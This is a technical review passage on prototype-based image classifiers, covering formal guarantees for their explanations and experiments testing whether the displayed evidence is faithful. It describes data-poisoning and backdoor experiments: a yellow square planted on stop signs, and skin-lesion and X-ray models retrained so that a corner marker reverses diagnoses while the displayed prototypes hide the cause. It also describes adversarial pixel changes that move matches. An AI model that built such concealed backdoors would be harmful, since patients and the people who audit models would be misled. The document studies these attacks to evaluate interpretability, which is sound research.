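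McTavish and colleagues propose converting the tree into a list of minimal sufficient conditions for each class. The list makes the same predictions as the tree and can sometimes make them even when data are missing. For example, a tree that computes "x₁ and x₂" by testing x₁ first can't continue if x₁ is unknown, but if x₂ is 0, the list still gives the answer, false. The conversion deliberately discards the order of the tests, so the list describes which inputs belong to each class but not the steps the tree takes to classify them.

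### What a path guarantees in a neural tree

The definitions also have consequences for neural trees. The two arguments below are short pieces of reasoning from those definitions, not published findings.

Suppose a tree uses hard routing, every node has its own prototype, and every combination of "present" and "absent" can occur. If the step "black wing present" is removed from a path that ends in a leaf for the scarlet tanager, a photograph that meets the remaining conditions still reaches the wing node, but it can then take either branch. The prototypes on the other branch do not appear on the original path, so the remaining conditions do not restrict where the photograph goes next, and it can end in any leaf of that branch. The wing step is therefore unnecessary only if all of those leaves also predict the tanager.

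The four-input tree behaves differently because it tests x₃ and x₄ on both sides of the root, so keeping those two conditions still controls the route when the condition on x₁ is dropped. A pruned ProtoTree has roughly one leaf per species, so a branch whose leaves all predict the same species should be rare. If such a tree used hard routing, nearly all its paths would be minimal.

The assumption that every combination can occur is doubtful for real photographs. A backbone might never find a match for a tanager's red throat without also finding one for its red chest. On a path that requires both, the chest step would then be unnecessary. Proving this would require analyzing the backbone, which the fast method for ordinary trees does not do. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) lists the types of model for which a program can find a minimal explanation in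 polynomial time. The list includes trees whose nodes combine several inputs only in restricted cases.

Soft routing weakens the guarantee because the other leaves also contribute to the prediction. If the displayed path has probability P and its leaf gives the tanager a probability of 1, the full average gives the tanager at least P. The other leaves have a total weight of 1 − P, and in the worst case they all assign probability 1 to the same other class. The tanager is therefore certain to be the predicted class only if P exceeds one half. In the earlier example where three rules gave three different classes, the most probable path had a probability of only 0.38, so no single path could guarantee the prediction.

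If the leaf is less certain, the path needs a higher probability. Let *q* be the probability that the leaf gives its favored class and *r* the highest probability it gives to any other. The path guarantees the prediction by itself only if

P > 1 / (1 + q − r)

The leaf for the handwritten 8 gave that class a probability of 0.90, so no rival class could have more than 0.10 there. In the worst case, where one rival has the full 0.10, the threshold is 0.556, and the path's probability of 0.56 just exceeds it.

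These thresholds are hard to meet on a long path. An eight-step path keeps more than half the probability only if its branch weights average at least about 0.92. In a ProtoTree, a "present" step reaches that weight only if the closest patch is within 0.09 of the prototype, and an "absent" step only if it is at least 2.5 away. The label switches from "present" to "absent" at a distance of 0.69, so readers need the path probability as well as the list of labels to check whether the guarantee holds.

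When P is below one half, a program may still be able to prove the prediction by using the contents of the other leaves, but the explanation then has to include those leaves. If the model takes its prediction from the most probable leaf, as Frosst and Hinton do, the branch weights along the path can be enough to guarantee the result. For example, with weights of 0.7 at both steps of a two-step path, the displayed leaf receives 0.49, and no other leaf can receive more than 0.30.

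### A list that fits two penguins

ProtoPNet adds up weighted match scores instead of following a path, and its usual display shows only the highest-scoring prototypes. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use an invented example to show why such a list may be insufficient. In the example, a model with five prototypes must distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins.

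| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Total for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

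If the display shows only the best match, both images get the same explanation, a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8. But the model classifies image A as a royal and image B as an emperor.

Displaying one more prototype is enough to guarantee the prediction for image A. The second-highest score is 3, for the emperor's neck patch. The list is in descending order, so the three remaining prototypes score at most 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal's crests score 0. The royal's total would still be higher, at 95 to the emperor's 81. The added prototype is evidence against the prediction, but it helps guarantee it by lowering the highest score the remaining prototypes could have.

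Soria and colleagues call a guaranteed explanation of this kind an abductive latent explanation. It is a set of facts about how an image's latent patches compare with the prototypes, and the model gives the same class to every image for which those facts hold. To verify an explanation, the program takes each rival class in turn and gives prototypes that favor the rival the highest scores consistent with those facts, and prototypes that favor the predicted class the lowest. The explanation is sufficient if the predicted class still scores higher than every rival.

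### How known distances limit unseen scores

The order of the list gives only a crude limit. Soria and colleagues obtain tighter ones from geometry, because the distances between the prototypes themselves are fixed after training. If a latent patch *z* lies at a known distance from prototype *p*, its distance to another prototype *q* has to satisfy

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

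For example, if a patch is 0.5 away from an emperor's beak, and that beak is 3 away from a royal's beak, then by the triangle inequality the patch must be between 2.5 and 3.5 away from the royal's beak. On ProtoPNet's scale, the patch's score for the royal's beak is therefore between 0.08 and 0.15, although the explanation doesn't include this comparison.

Distances to two prototypes further restrict where the patch can be. Each distance places it on the surface of a sphere around one prototype, so it must lie where the two surfaces meet. The program encloses that region in a smaller sphere. If the distances are 3 and 4 and the prototypes are 5 apart, the patch lies 2.4 away from a known point between the prototypes. Each further distance either shrinks the enclosing sphere or leaves it the same size.

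Either method starts by adding pairs of a patch and a prototype until the limits guarantee the prediction. It then removes every pair the guarantee doesn't need. The program avoids the general-purpose solvers that make proofs about individual pixels slow. But a prototype's score is its best match anywhere in the image, so limiting that score usually requires information about many patches, and the number of pairs can become very large.

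### How long a guaranteed explanation is

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of prototypes a ranked list needs to guarantee the prediction.

| Images | Prototypes in the model | Needed when the prediction is right | Needed when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | – |
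| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CUB | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

They conclude that nearly all of the original ten-prototype explanations are misleading. The averages make this very plausible for CUB and CIFAR-100, but the conclusion is too strong for Stanford Cars, where an average of 12.3 is compatible with many correct predictions that need fewer than ten prototypes.

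The geometric methods shortened some explanations and greatly lengthened others. For correct predictions on CIFAR-10, explanations based on the triangle inequality needed an average of 6.6 patch-prototype pairs, compared with 36.9 prototypes in a ranked list. On CUB, they needed 671 pairs for correct predictions and 98,000 for incorrect ones, which is every combination of the 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes.

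Wrong predictions probably need longer explanations because the winning class has a smaller lead, so the program has to rule out more ways for another class to overtake it. Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation length as a sign of uncertainty. This looks promising on Stanford Cars, where explanations for wrong predictions are on average more than ten times as long, but much less so on CIFAR-100, where the averages differ by only 8%. The size of the lead, which the model already computes, might give much the same warning.

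The lists may also be longer than necessary. The proof allows for every combination of scores within the limits, even those no photograph could produce. Image B in the penguin example is only a list of scores, and no one has shown that a real picture has them. A shorter list might therefore be enough for all real images, but proving that would again require analyzing the backbone.

A ProtoTree becomes a hard tree if it predicts from the greedy path alone. On CUB, this change loses almost no accuracy, and a path of at most nine steps guarantees the class. ProtoPNet needs 217 prototypes to give the same kind of guarantee for a typical correct prediction.

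### Guarantees for newer prototype models

The geometric limits depend on ProtoPNet's use of ordinary distance, which many later models have abandoned. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, derive limits for four other designs:

- TesNet compares directions, so the program applies the triangle inequality to angles. If a patch is 20 degrees from one prototype and that prototype is 70 degrees from another, the patch is between 50 and 90 degrees from the other.
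- In PIP-Net, the similarities of one patch to all the prototypes add up to 1. If one of them is 0.9, the others share the remaining 0.1.
- Gaussian models give each prototype its own width. Multiplying by that width recovers an ordinary distance, and the method with spheres applies as before.
- ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its best match. The program limits both numbers and combines the worst cases.

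The ranked list needs no new geometry, which makes it the easiest way to compare the models. These are the results on CUB, with the average number of prototypes and the standard deviation between images:

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 218 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 | 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 156 |
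| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 38 |

Prototype models therefore don't have to give long explanations. PIP-Net's explanations average 18 prototypes, about twice the length of a ProtoTree path, and the large standard deviation suggests that most use fewer than 18 while a few use many more. ProtoPool's 67 is less impressive than it looks because it is about 30% of all the model's prototypes.

Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's results to its weights, which are never negative and are mostly zero. A prototype with zero weight for a class cannot affect that class's score, so fewer unknowns remain. On Oxford Pets, TesNet needed 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16, while PIP-Net's best method needed 30. This seems to contradict their claim that PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on all three datasets they tested.

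The geometric methods scaled poorly. They timed out on CUB for TesNet and the Gaussian model. For ProtoPNet, the method with spheres took about 41 minutes per image on average, compared with one second for the ranked list.

### Guarantees about vectors, not pictures

A guarantee for a ranked list covers only images with exactly the same scores for the listed prototypes. If the royal's beak prototype scores 7.9 instead of 8 on another penguin image, the guarantee doesn't cover that image, even though the model would probably classify it the same way. A step in a hard ProtoTree, by contrast, covers a range of distances, since "present" includes every distance up to 0.69.

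The conditions also concern feature vectors, which the reader never sees. Any photograph with these scores is guaranteed to receive this class, but a photograph that a person would judge similar may not have these scores, and the pictures in the display may not show what the vectors encode. Soria and colleagues added names such as "royal's beak" to the penguin example to make it easier to follow.

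## Experiments on where in the image the evidence comes from

The guarantees for paths and ranked lists concern feature vectors, but readers see rectangular crops of photographs. When a display marks a bird's head as the match for a prototype, readers assume the head produced the score. Researchers have tested this assumption by altering pixels inside or outside the marked region and measuring how the score changes.

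### Why the marked region can be wrong

The standard display, an enlarged similarity map, treats each latent patch as a summary of the image square beneath it. In a convolutional network, the usual backbone for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a unit in the first layer might combine a block of 3 by 3 pixels. A unit in the second layer combines 3 by 3 of those units and so depends on 5 by 5 pixels. This area, called the receptive field, grows from layer to layer. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) that a similarity score in the last layers may depend on the entire image. ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field, but the display never uses it.

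ProtoTree's display discards even more information. It sets every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the map, so the picture is always a patch of roughly the same size around one cell. Two networks with very different weights would produce the same picture if their best matches fell in the same cell.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the standard display with two kinds of saliency map. Both trace a prototype's highest similarity score back through the backbone, so they take the backbone's weights into account.

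SmoothGrad uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. It adds random noise to several copies of the photograph and averages their gradients to make the result more stable. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies and multiplied the gradients by the pixel values.

The other method is Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) introduced in *This looks more like that*. It divides the score among the pixels in stages:

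1. It assigns the whole score to the latent patch that matched best.
2. It divides the score among the numbers in that patch, giving more to those closest to the corresponding numbers in the prototype. A number that differs by 0.1 gets about four times as much as one that differs by 0.2.
3. It moves back through the backbone one layer at a time and divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions.
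4. At the first layer, the shares reach the pixels.

Both methods are post-hoc explanations, which prototype models were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Deleting the most important pixels

A deletion test checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest matter to the score. If the map is faithful, removing those pixels should make the score fall quickly. Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened the top-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and recalculated the similarity at the same cell after each step. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, almost exactly the area of one latent patch's square.

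The score for each test is the area under the curve of remaining similarity, scaled so that 200 means the deletions had no effect. Lower scores are better. The first number in each table cell is for prototypes in their own training photographs, and the second is for matches in test photographs. All the models have a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Model and images | Standard display | SmoothGrad | Relevance propagation |
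|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, CUB | 196 / 190 | 181 / 164 | 153 / 130 |
| ProtoTree, Stanford Cars | 192 / 181 | 175 / 168 | 150 / 142 |
| ProtoPNet, CUB cropped to the bird | 78 / 142 | 74 / 132 | 62 / 121 |
| ProtoPNet, Stanford Cars | 91 / 176 | 68 / 141 | 61 / 136 |

A score of 196 means that an average of 98% of the similarity remained as the pixels that ProtoTree's own display marks as the match were blackened. When relevance propagation was used to select the pixels instead, about 77% remained. A shorter paper on the same experiments, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), adds a baseline that ranks the pixels at random. With this random ranking, 99% of the similarity remained for ProtoTree's prototypes on CUB, so ProtoTree's own display was hardly better than chance.

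ProtoPNet's display did much better than random maps on CUB, leaving 39% of the similarity for prototypes compared with 77% for the random maps. ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's numbers are not directly comparable, because their similarity formulas react differently to small changes. Moving a patch from an exact match to a squared distance of 0.01 halves ProtoPNet's score but lowers ProtoTree's by less than 10%. Cropping also makes it harder for any display to miss the bird.

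Even when relevance propagation was used to select the pixels, deleting 2% of the image left most of ProtoTree's similarity score intact. Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the test and had to delete about 7% of the image, an area larger than three latent-patch squares, before the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value. For ProtoPNet with the same type of backbone, deleting less than 2% was enough. They suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes respond to larger areas because all the classes share them, although the difference in similarity formulas could also explain part of the gap.

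### Prototypes that seem to lie on the background

CUB includes an outline of each bird, so a program can check whether the marked pixels fall on it. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of its marked pixels overlapped the bird. With the standard display, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matches in test photographs were on the background. The figures were 8.7% and 14.5% with SmoothGrad, and both were 0.5% with relevance propagation, which left only one prototype on the background.

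This casts doubt on whether one of Nauta and colleagues' trees relied on the patch of sky they called a learned bias, and whether another relied on a green leaf. The standard display could have marked the sky or the leaf when the bird next to it produced the score. The same problem casts doubt on their more favorable conclusion that most of the learned prototypes are "semantically relevant", to the extent that the conclusion relies on the same pictures.

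However, the new figures don't prove that the background is irrelevant. Xu-Darme and colleagues trained their own ProtoTree, so they did not test the original sky and leaf prototypes. Their 5% threshold is also lenient, since a prototype with 90% of its marked pixels on the sky would still count as on the bird. In one of their examples, the standard display suggests that the tree is comparing branches. The saliency maps show that it also uses the bird, but the branches may still contribute to the match.

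### A yellow square the display failed to reveal

The same imprecision can hide a real bias. Gautam and colleagues added a small yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training photographs. The ProtoPNet they trained recognized 100% of test stop signs with the square but only 6.5% without it, so it had learned to rely on the square.

None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly showed the square in the standard display, although two seemed to cover part of it. Removing those two reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, which suggested that they contained the information about it. But when Gautam and colleagues retrained only the weights of the last layer, accuracy rose again to 88.8%. The remaining eight prototypes had not changed, so they must also have contained information about the square. On signs without the square, accuracy stayed at 38.2%.

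In a second experiment, only half of the training stop signs had the square. The display again pointed to two prototypes, but removing them left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. Relevance propagation highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, though more strongly for some than for others.

In a third experiment, Gautam and colleagues imitated an attack by putting the square on 15% of the training stop signs and labelling those signs as speed limits. The model then classified only 1% of marked stop signs correctly. In the display, a single speed-limit prototype appeared to have learned the square. Removing that prototype raised accuracy only to 6.5%, and retraining the last layer then lowered it to 2.5%.

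The accuracy figures are the strongest part of this evidence because they do not depend on any saliency map. They show that deleting a prototype may not remove a bias, even if the display correctly identifies that prototype as carrying it.

Relevance propagation also helped locate a naturally occurring bias. In a public image collection, 15% to 20% of the horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the standard display marked a corner that contained both grass and the watermark, while relevance propagation marked the watermark's text.

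### Changing only what lies outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing a photograph outside the box that marks a prototype's match affects the prototype's score. It should not if the box contains the evidence. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map. They then made 40 small adjustments to the pixels outside the box, each chosen to lower that prototype's score as much as possible.

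| Model | Fall in the prototype's score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

Pixels outside the box can therefore influence the score in all four models. The box also moved. For ProtoTree, the old and new boxes shared 72% of their combined area on average.

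ProtoTree lost the most accuracy, 12.1 points, although its similarity score fell by only 6.5%. A fall of that size would reduce a similarity of 0.9 to about 0.84, which still counts as "present". The lost accuracy probably comes largely from other nodes, because the area outside one prototype's box includes the rest of the bird, which other prototypes are supposed to match. So the change in the prototype's own score is a better measure of whether its box is misleading.

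These are also worst-case figures, because the program searched for the most damaging changes. They show how far outside pixels can affect a score, not how much they do in an ordinary photograph. The explanation based on receptive fields has some support, since ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0% with a VGG16 backbone, which has a narrower receptive field than the ResNet-34 used in the table.

Sacha and colleagues also trained the models to rely less on outside pixels. They had the model process each photograph a second time with everything outside one prototype's region blacked out, and added a loss that penalizes any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. With both measures, the fall in ProtoTree's score shrank to 1.7%, and its accuracy after the attack rose from 70.4% to 78.0%. Accuracy on unaltered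 photographs did not fall. ProtoPool improved much less, and its score still fell by 8.4%. The second pass increased training time by about 40%.

### What deletion cannot settle, and birds with removable parts

A photograph with blackened pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the score may mean that the model has lost evidence or that it is reacting to the black pixels. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited this problem by deleting no more than 2% of the image in their main comparison, but a small deletion can miss evidence spread over a larger area. Their random maps help to separate the loss of evidence from the reaction to black pixels. For ProtoTree, blackening random pixels hardly changed the score, so the larger fall with relevance propagation depends on which pixels were deleted. For ProtoPNet's prototypes on CUB, random deletion reduced the similarity by almost a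 quarter.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each defined by a combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Some training pictures lack one or more parts, and the correct answer for such a picture is every species that fits the remaining parts. Because the training data includes beakless birds, removing the beak from a test picture doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of image, and the fall in the class score gives an estimate of how much the beak mattered.

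They call these estimates "ground truth" but acknowledge the simplifying assumption that the model uses each part separately. Suppose a model can recognize a species from either its beak or its tail. Removing only one would leave the score unchanged, so both would appear unimportant, although removing both would change the answer. Every test that removes one region at a time has this weakness, including tests on real photographs.

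On this dataset, ProtoPNet's explanations were a weak guide to how much each part mattered. Of 1,000 patches that it marked in test pictures, 26.3% touched none of the five parts and 18.5% contained four or five of them. Only 510 patches shared any type of part with the prototype they supposedly resembled. These counts describe the marked patches, so they don't show whether the model used the wrong region or the display marked the wrong one. Given the results on real birds, the second explanation is plausible for many of the patches that missed every part.

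BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, performed best overall. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this is because it processes regions more independently. The dataset is much simpler than real photographs, so failures on it are more informative than successes.

### Encoding each region alone

The problem is worse in vision transformers, because their self-attention layers let every patch draw information from every other patch. After a few layers, the vector at the position of a bird's head may also describe its tail and the branch it sits on. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, call this leakage and propose a direct test, the isolation audit. They pass the patches of each explained region through the transformer without any patches from outside the region, then let the model classify the image as usual.

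They tested six models on CUB. The "retrained" column shows accuracy after they retrained the last layers with the regions kept apart.

| Model | Original | Regions encoded alone | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
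| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

The first five lost between 33 and 82 percentage points of accuracy. SOP, which already encodes its groups of features separately, lost only five points and gained accuracy when retrained.

Accuracy fell partly because the model lost information from outside each region and partly because it had to process fragments unlike the whole images it was trained on. Retraining helps to separate these two effects. PDiscoFormer recovered to within four points of its original accuracy, so its regions contain nearly enough information to classify the birds, even though the original model relied on information passing between them. ProtoViT recovered very little. Its regions cover only about 16% of the image on average, and when Tomczyk and colleagues replaced them with larger parts, its accuracy after retraining rose to 44.8%.

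Further controls rule out a fault in the procedure. ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and Zhu and colleagues' model kept their published accuracy when the whole image counted as a single region. Zhu and colleagues' model still reached 87.8% accuracy when all its explained regions were encoded together, but this fell steadily as the program divided the regions further. Arbitrary blocks caused a similar decline, so the result does not depend on exactly where a model draws its regions. Tomczyk and colleagues caution against treating the lost accuracy as the share of the decision that leaks.

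They measured leakage more directly by painting over a part with the image's mean color and checking how much evidence the model still assigned to it. In their illustrated comparison, existing models retained 75% to 95% of the evidence. Over 200 test images, the averages for the five models that collapsed in the audit ranged from 66% to 86%. A high score for the bird's head would therefore stay much the same if the head were painted over.

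None of these experiments included ProtoTree, whose convolutional backbone mixes distant regions less freely than a vision transformer does. The experiments are more relevant to ViTree, which displays patches selected from a vision transformer. Tomczyk and colleagues did not test ViTree, but its patches pass through the same kind of attention layers, so the representation of a selected patch may contain evidence from elsewhere in the image.

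### A classifier built from isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues also propose a model, IsoPartFormer, that prevents leakage by design. It separates the object from the background and divides the object into up to six parts, which are meant to cover the same regions in every image. It learns these parts without part labels. Each part then passes through the transformer alone, with positions recorded relative to the part's own center.

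Some evidence depends on two parts together, such as a dark head above a pale breast, so the model also computes a feature vector for each pair of parts (15 pairs for six parts), using only those two parts. It compares every part and every pair with a learned prototype for each class, and the class score is the exact sum of these comparisons. The display can therefore report a separate contribution for each part and each pair.

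IsoPartFormer reached 91.9% accuracy on CUB. The same model with unrestricted attention reached 92.6%, and a plain classifier with the same backbone reached 92.1%, so isolation lowered accuracy by less than one point. Across 11 image collections, IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for the best existing model in the comparison. Part of that lead comes from a larger backbone, because a version closer in size to its competitors averaged 93.0%. IsoPartFormer needs about 3.5 times as much computation per image as the plain classifier, mostly to find the object and its parts.

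The version with unrestricted attention is the most useful comparison for leakage because it has the same parts and scoring rule as IsoPartFormer. It still assigned a painted-over part 86.0% of the original evidence, while IsoPartFormer assigned it 5.9%, which can come only from the replacement color. IsoPartFormer's reported contributions also predict what happens when a part is removed. The rank correlation between the reported and actual effects, where 1 means an identical ordering of the parts, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the six existing models.

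The guarantee applies only once the parts are fixed. The steps that crop the image, separate the object and divide it into parts use the whole photograph, so the background can still influence which pixels count as the head. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part and let the model find the parts again, the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62 in a pixel-based version of the test. They also replaced the background with one from a different photograph. The evidence did not change when they kept the original parts, but when the model found the parts again, the crop moved in 95% of the images and the predicted species changed in 21.5%.

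## Experiments on what a match with a prototype means

A box can mark the right part of a photograph without showing why the model matched it to a prototype. If both show a bird's head, the model compares their feature vectors, and the resulting score may come from the color of the feathers, the outline of the bill, a stripe near the eye or a trace that people can't see. Researchers have tried to find out which of these matters by altering photographs, prototypes or single visual properties and recording how the scores change.

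### Similar vectors and dissimilar pictures

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand ProtoPNet's matches only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested both directions of this condition on CUB, using ProtoPNets with three different backbones.

To test whether a high score implies a visible resemblance, researchers took correctly classified photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype matching a bird's head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the score there and raise it somewhere else. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In one published example, the network still classified the species correctly, but the head prototype now matched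 the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received.

In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-18 backbone, the search moved at least one of the five best matches to an arbitrary other patch for 99.5% of 200 test photographs. With a ResNet-34 backbone, it did so for 93.0%. These are worst cases, like Sacha and colleagues' figures for changes outside the box.

The other half of the condition failed even without an attacker. JPEG compression, which shrinks image files, leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, left those of the other 100 unchanged, and trained on the mixture. The three networks reached 80% to 82% accuracy on test photographs treated the same way, but only 45% to 50% on uncompressed ones.

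Half of the species had the same photographs in both tests, so the whole loss came from the other half, where accuracy must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression traces to recognize those species. This was not visible in the display, which showed a bird part with a high score. The score fell sharply when the traces were absent, although the two pictures looked almost identical. Scores also fell by different proportions, so different prototypes ranked highest. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this more worrying in medicine, where images may come from several sources and people are worse at spotting an absurd match than with birds.

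### Birds recognized by car parts

If pictures of prototypes explain a bird classifier, replacing them with pictures of something else should ruin its accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested this in *Birds look like cars* with ProtoViT, a prototype model built on a vision transformer. In models trained on CUB, they replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from another image collection, then retrained the last layer. One replacement set came from Stanford Cars and another from 13 bird species not in CUB. The table shows accuracy on CUB, averaged over five runs.

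| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the CaiT backbone, using car parts as prototypes instead of parts of unfamiliar birds left accuracy almost the same but made the explanations useless. For a least auklet, the most important match paired the bird's eye with a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

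A likely reason is that the model has 2,000 prototypes. Together, their similarity scores may describe a photograph in enough detail for the last layer to learn to identify the species, whatever the prototypes are, just as distances to enough landmarks fix a position on a map.

The altered display is truthful only in that the model does compare birds with car parts. The experiment undermines the inference that an accurate model has meaningful prototypes. Some matches seem reasonable, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork. Baniecki and Biecek warn that readers also look for reasons like this in ordinary bird prototypes, and usually find them.

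They also built models whose explanations concealed the cause of a prediction. They retrained PIP-Net models that classified skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small marker in a corner of the image would reverse the diagnosis. In one version, the displayed prototypes stayed close to those for the unmarked image. In a second, the prototypes changed to support the false diagnosis convincingly. With the most vulnerable backbone, accuracy on unmarked skin images hardly changed (87.6% before retraining, 87.5% and 87.6% after), while the marker reversed 91.0% of diagnoses in the first version and 97.3% in the second.

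PIP-Net adds up weighted prototype scores, so a diagnosis can't change unless some score does. In one example, a single plausible-looking new match was enough to change the diagnosis. Looking through all the prototypes in advance would not expose the manipulation, because the training photographs that illustrate them don't contain the marker. In some cases the concealment failed and the display highlighted the marker. An attacker also needs control over the training, so the risk mainly concerns models obtained from someone else.

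### Changing one property at a time

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed a way to say in words what a prototype responds to. They make five altered copies of a photograph, each with one property changed:

- hue, by shifting every color
- saturation, by blending the photograph with its grey version
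- contrast, by blending it with a uniform grey
- shape, by bending it along a wave
- texture, by smoothing away fine detail

If the change in hue were large and the change in texture small, color would seem more important than texture. To prevent this, the five alterations were adjusted until each moved the training photographs by the same average distance in the backbone's feature space.

The importance of a property for one photograph is the fall in the prototype's score at the same patch. If the original scores 5.0 and the copy with shifted colors scores 3.5, hue has an importance of 1.5. To label the prototype as a whole, the method averages these falls over all the training photographs and gives more weight to those that matched well. Suppose a second photograph barely matches, with a score of 0.5 that drops by 0.1. A plain average would be 0.8, but the weighted one is

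(5.0 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (5.0 + 0.5) ≈ 1.37

The weights matter because a photograph without the prototype already has a score near zero, so changing its hue can barely lower the score. In an unweighted average, these small drops would make hue seem unimportant.

One prototype in Nauta and colleagues' ProtoPNet shows a bird's webbed feet. Its label gives hue as the dominant property and shape as a minor one, although a reader would probably assume that the prototype detects webbing. To check the label, they looked up the prototype's best matches among photographs of other species and found that these birds had red feet in common. Another prototype appears to show a red eye, but hue had little importance for it, and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye.

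The labels can also distinguish prototypes that look alike. Of four white pelican prototypes that seem interchangeable to a person, one depends mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Across all 2,000 prototypes, the importance of hue varied most, while saturation and contrast rarely mattered much.

A label describes an average, so individual photographs can differ from it. Shape was the most important property of one prototype overall, but some photographs matched it because of their hue, texture or contrast. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing away texture can soften an outline. Nobody knows the correct labels, so the check against other photographs is the best evidence for the computed labels. The statistical evidence is weaker because the paper reports no significant difference between labels computed from training and from test photographs, but gives very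 small p-values, which would normally indicate a difference.

### Consistency, stability and purity

Checking prototypes one by one takes time and makes it easy to choose examples selectively. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two automatic scores that use CUB's annotations of 15 body parts. For each photograph, a program draws a 72-by-72-pixel box around the prototype's best match and records which parts lie inside.

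- **Consistency** is the share of prototypes that keep to one body part. A prototype passes if the same part, such as the bill, falls inside the box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its class.
- **Stability** is the share of cases in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after the program adds random noise to the photograph.

These are the results with a ResNet-34 backbone:

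| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

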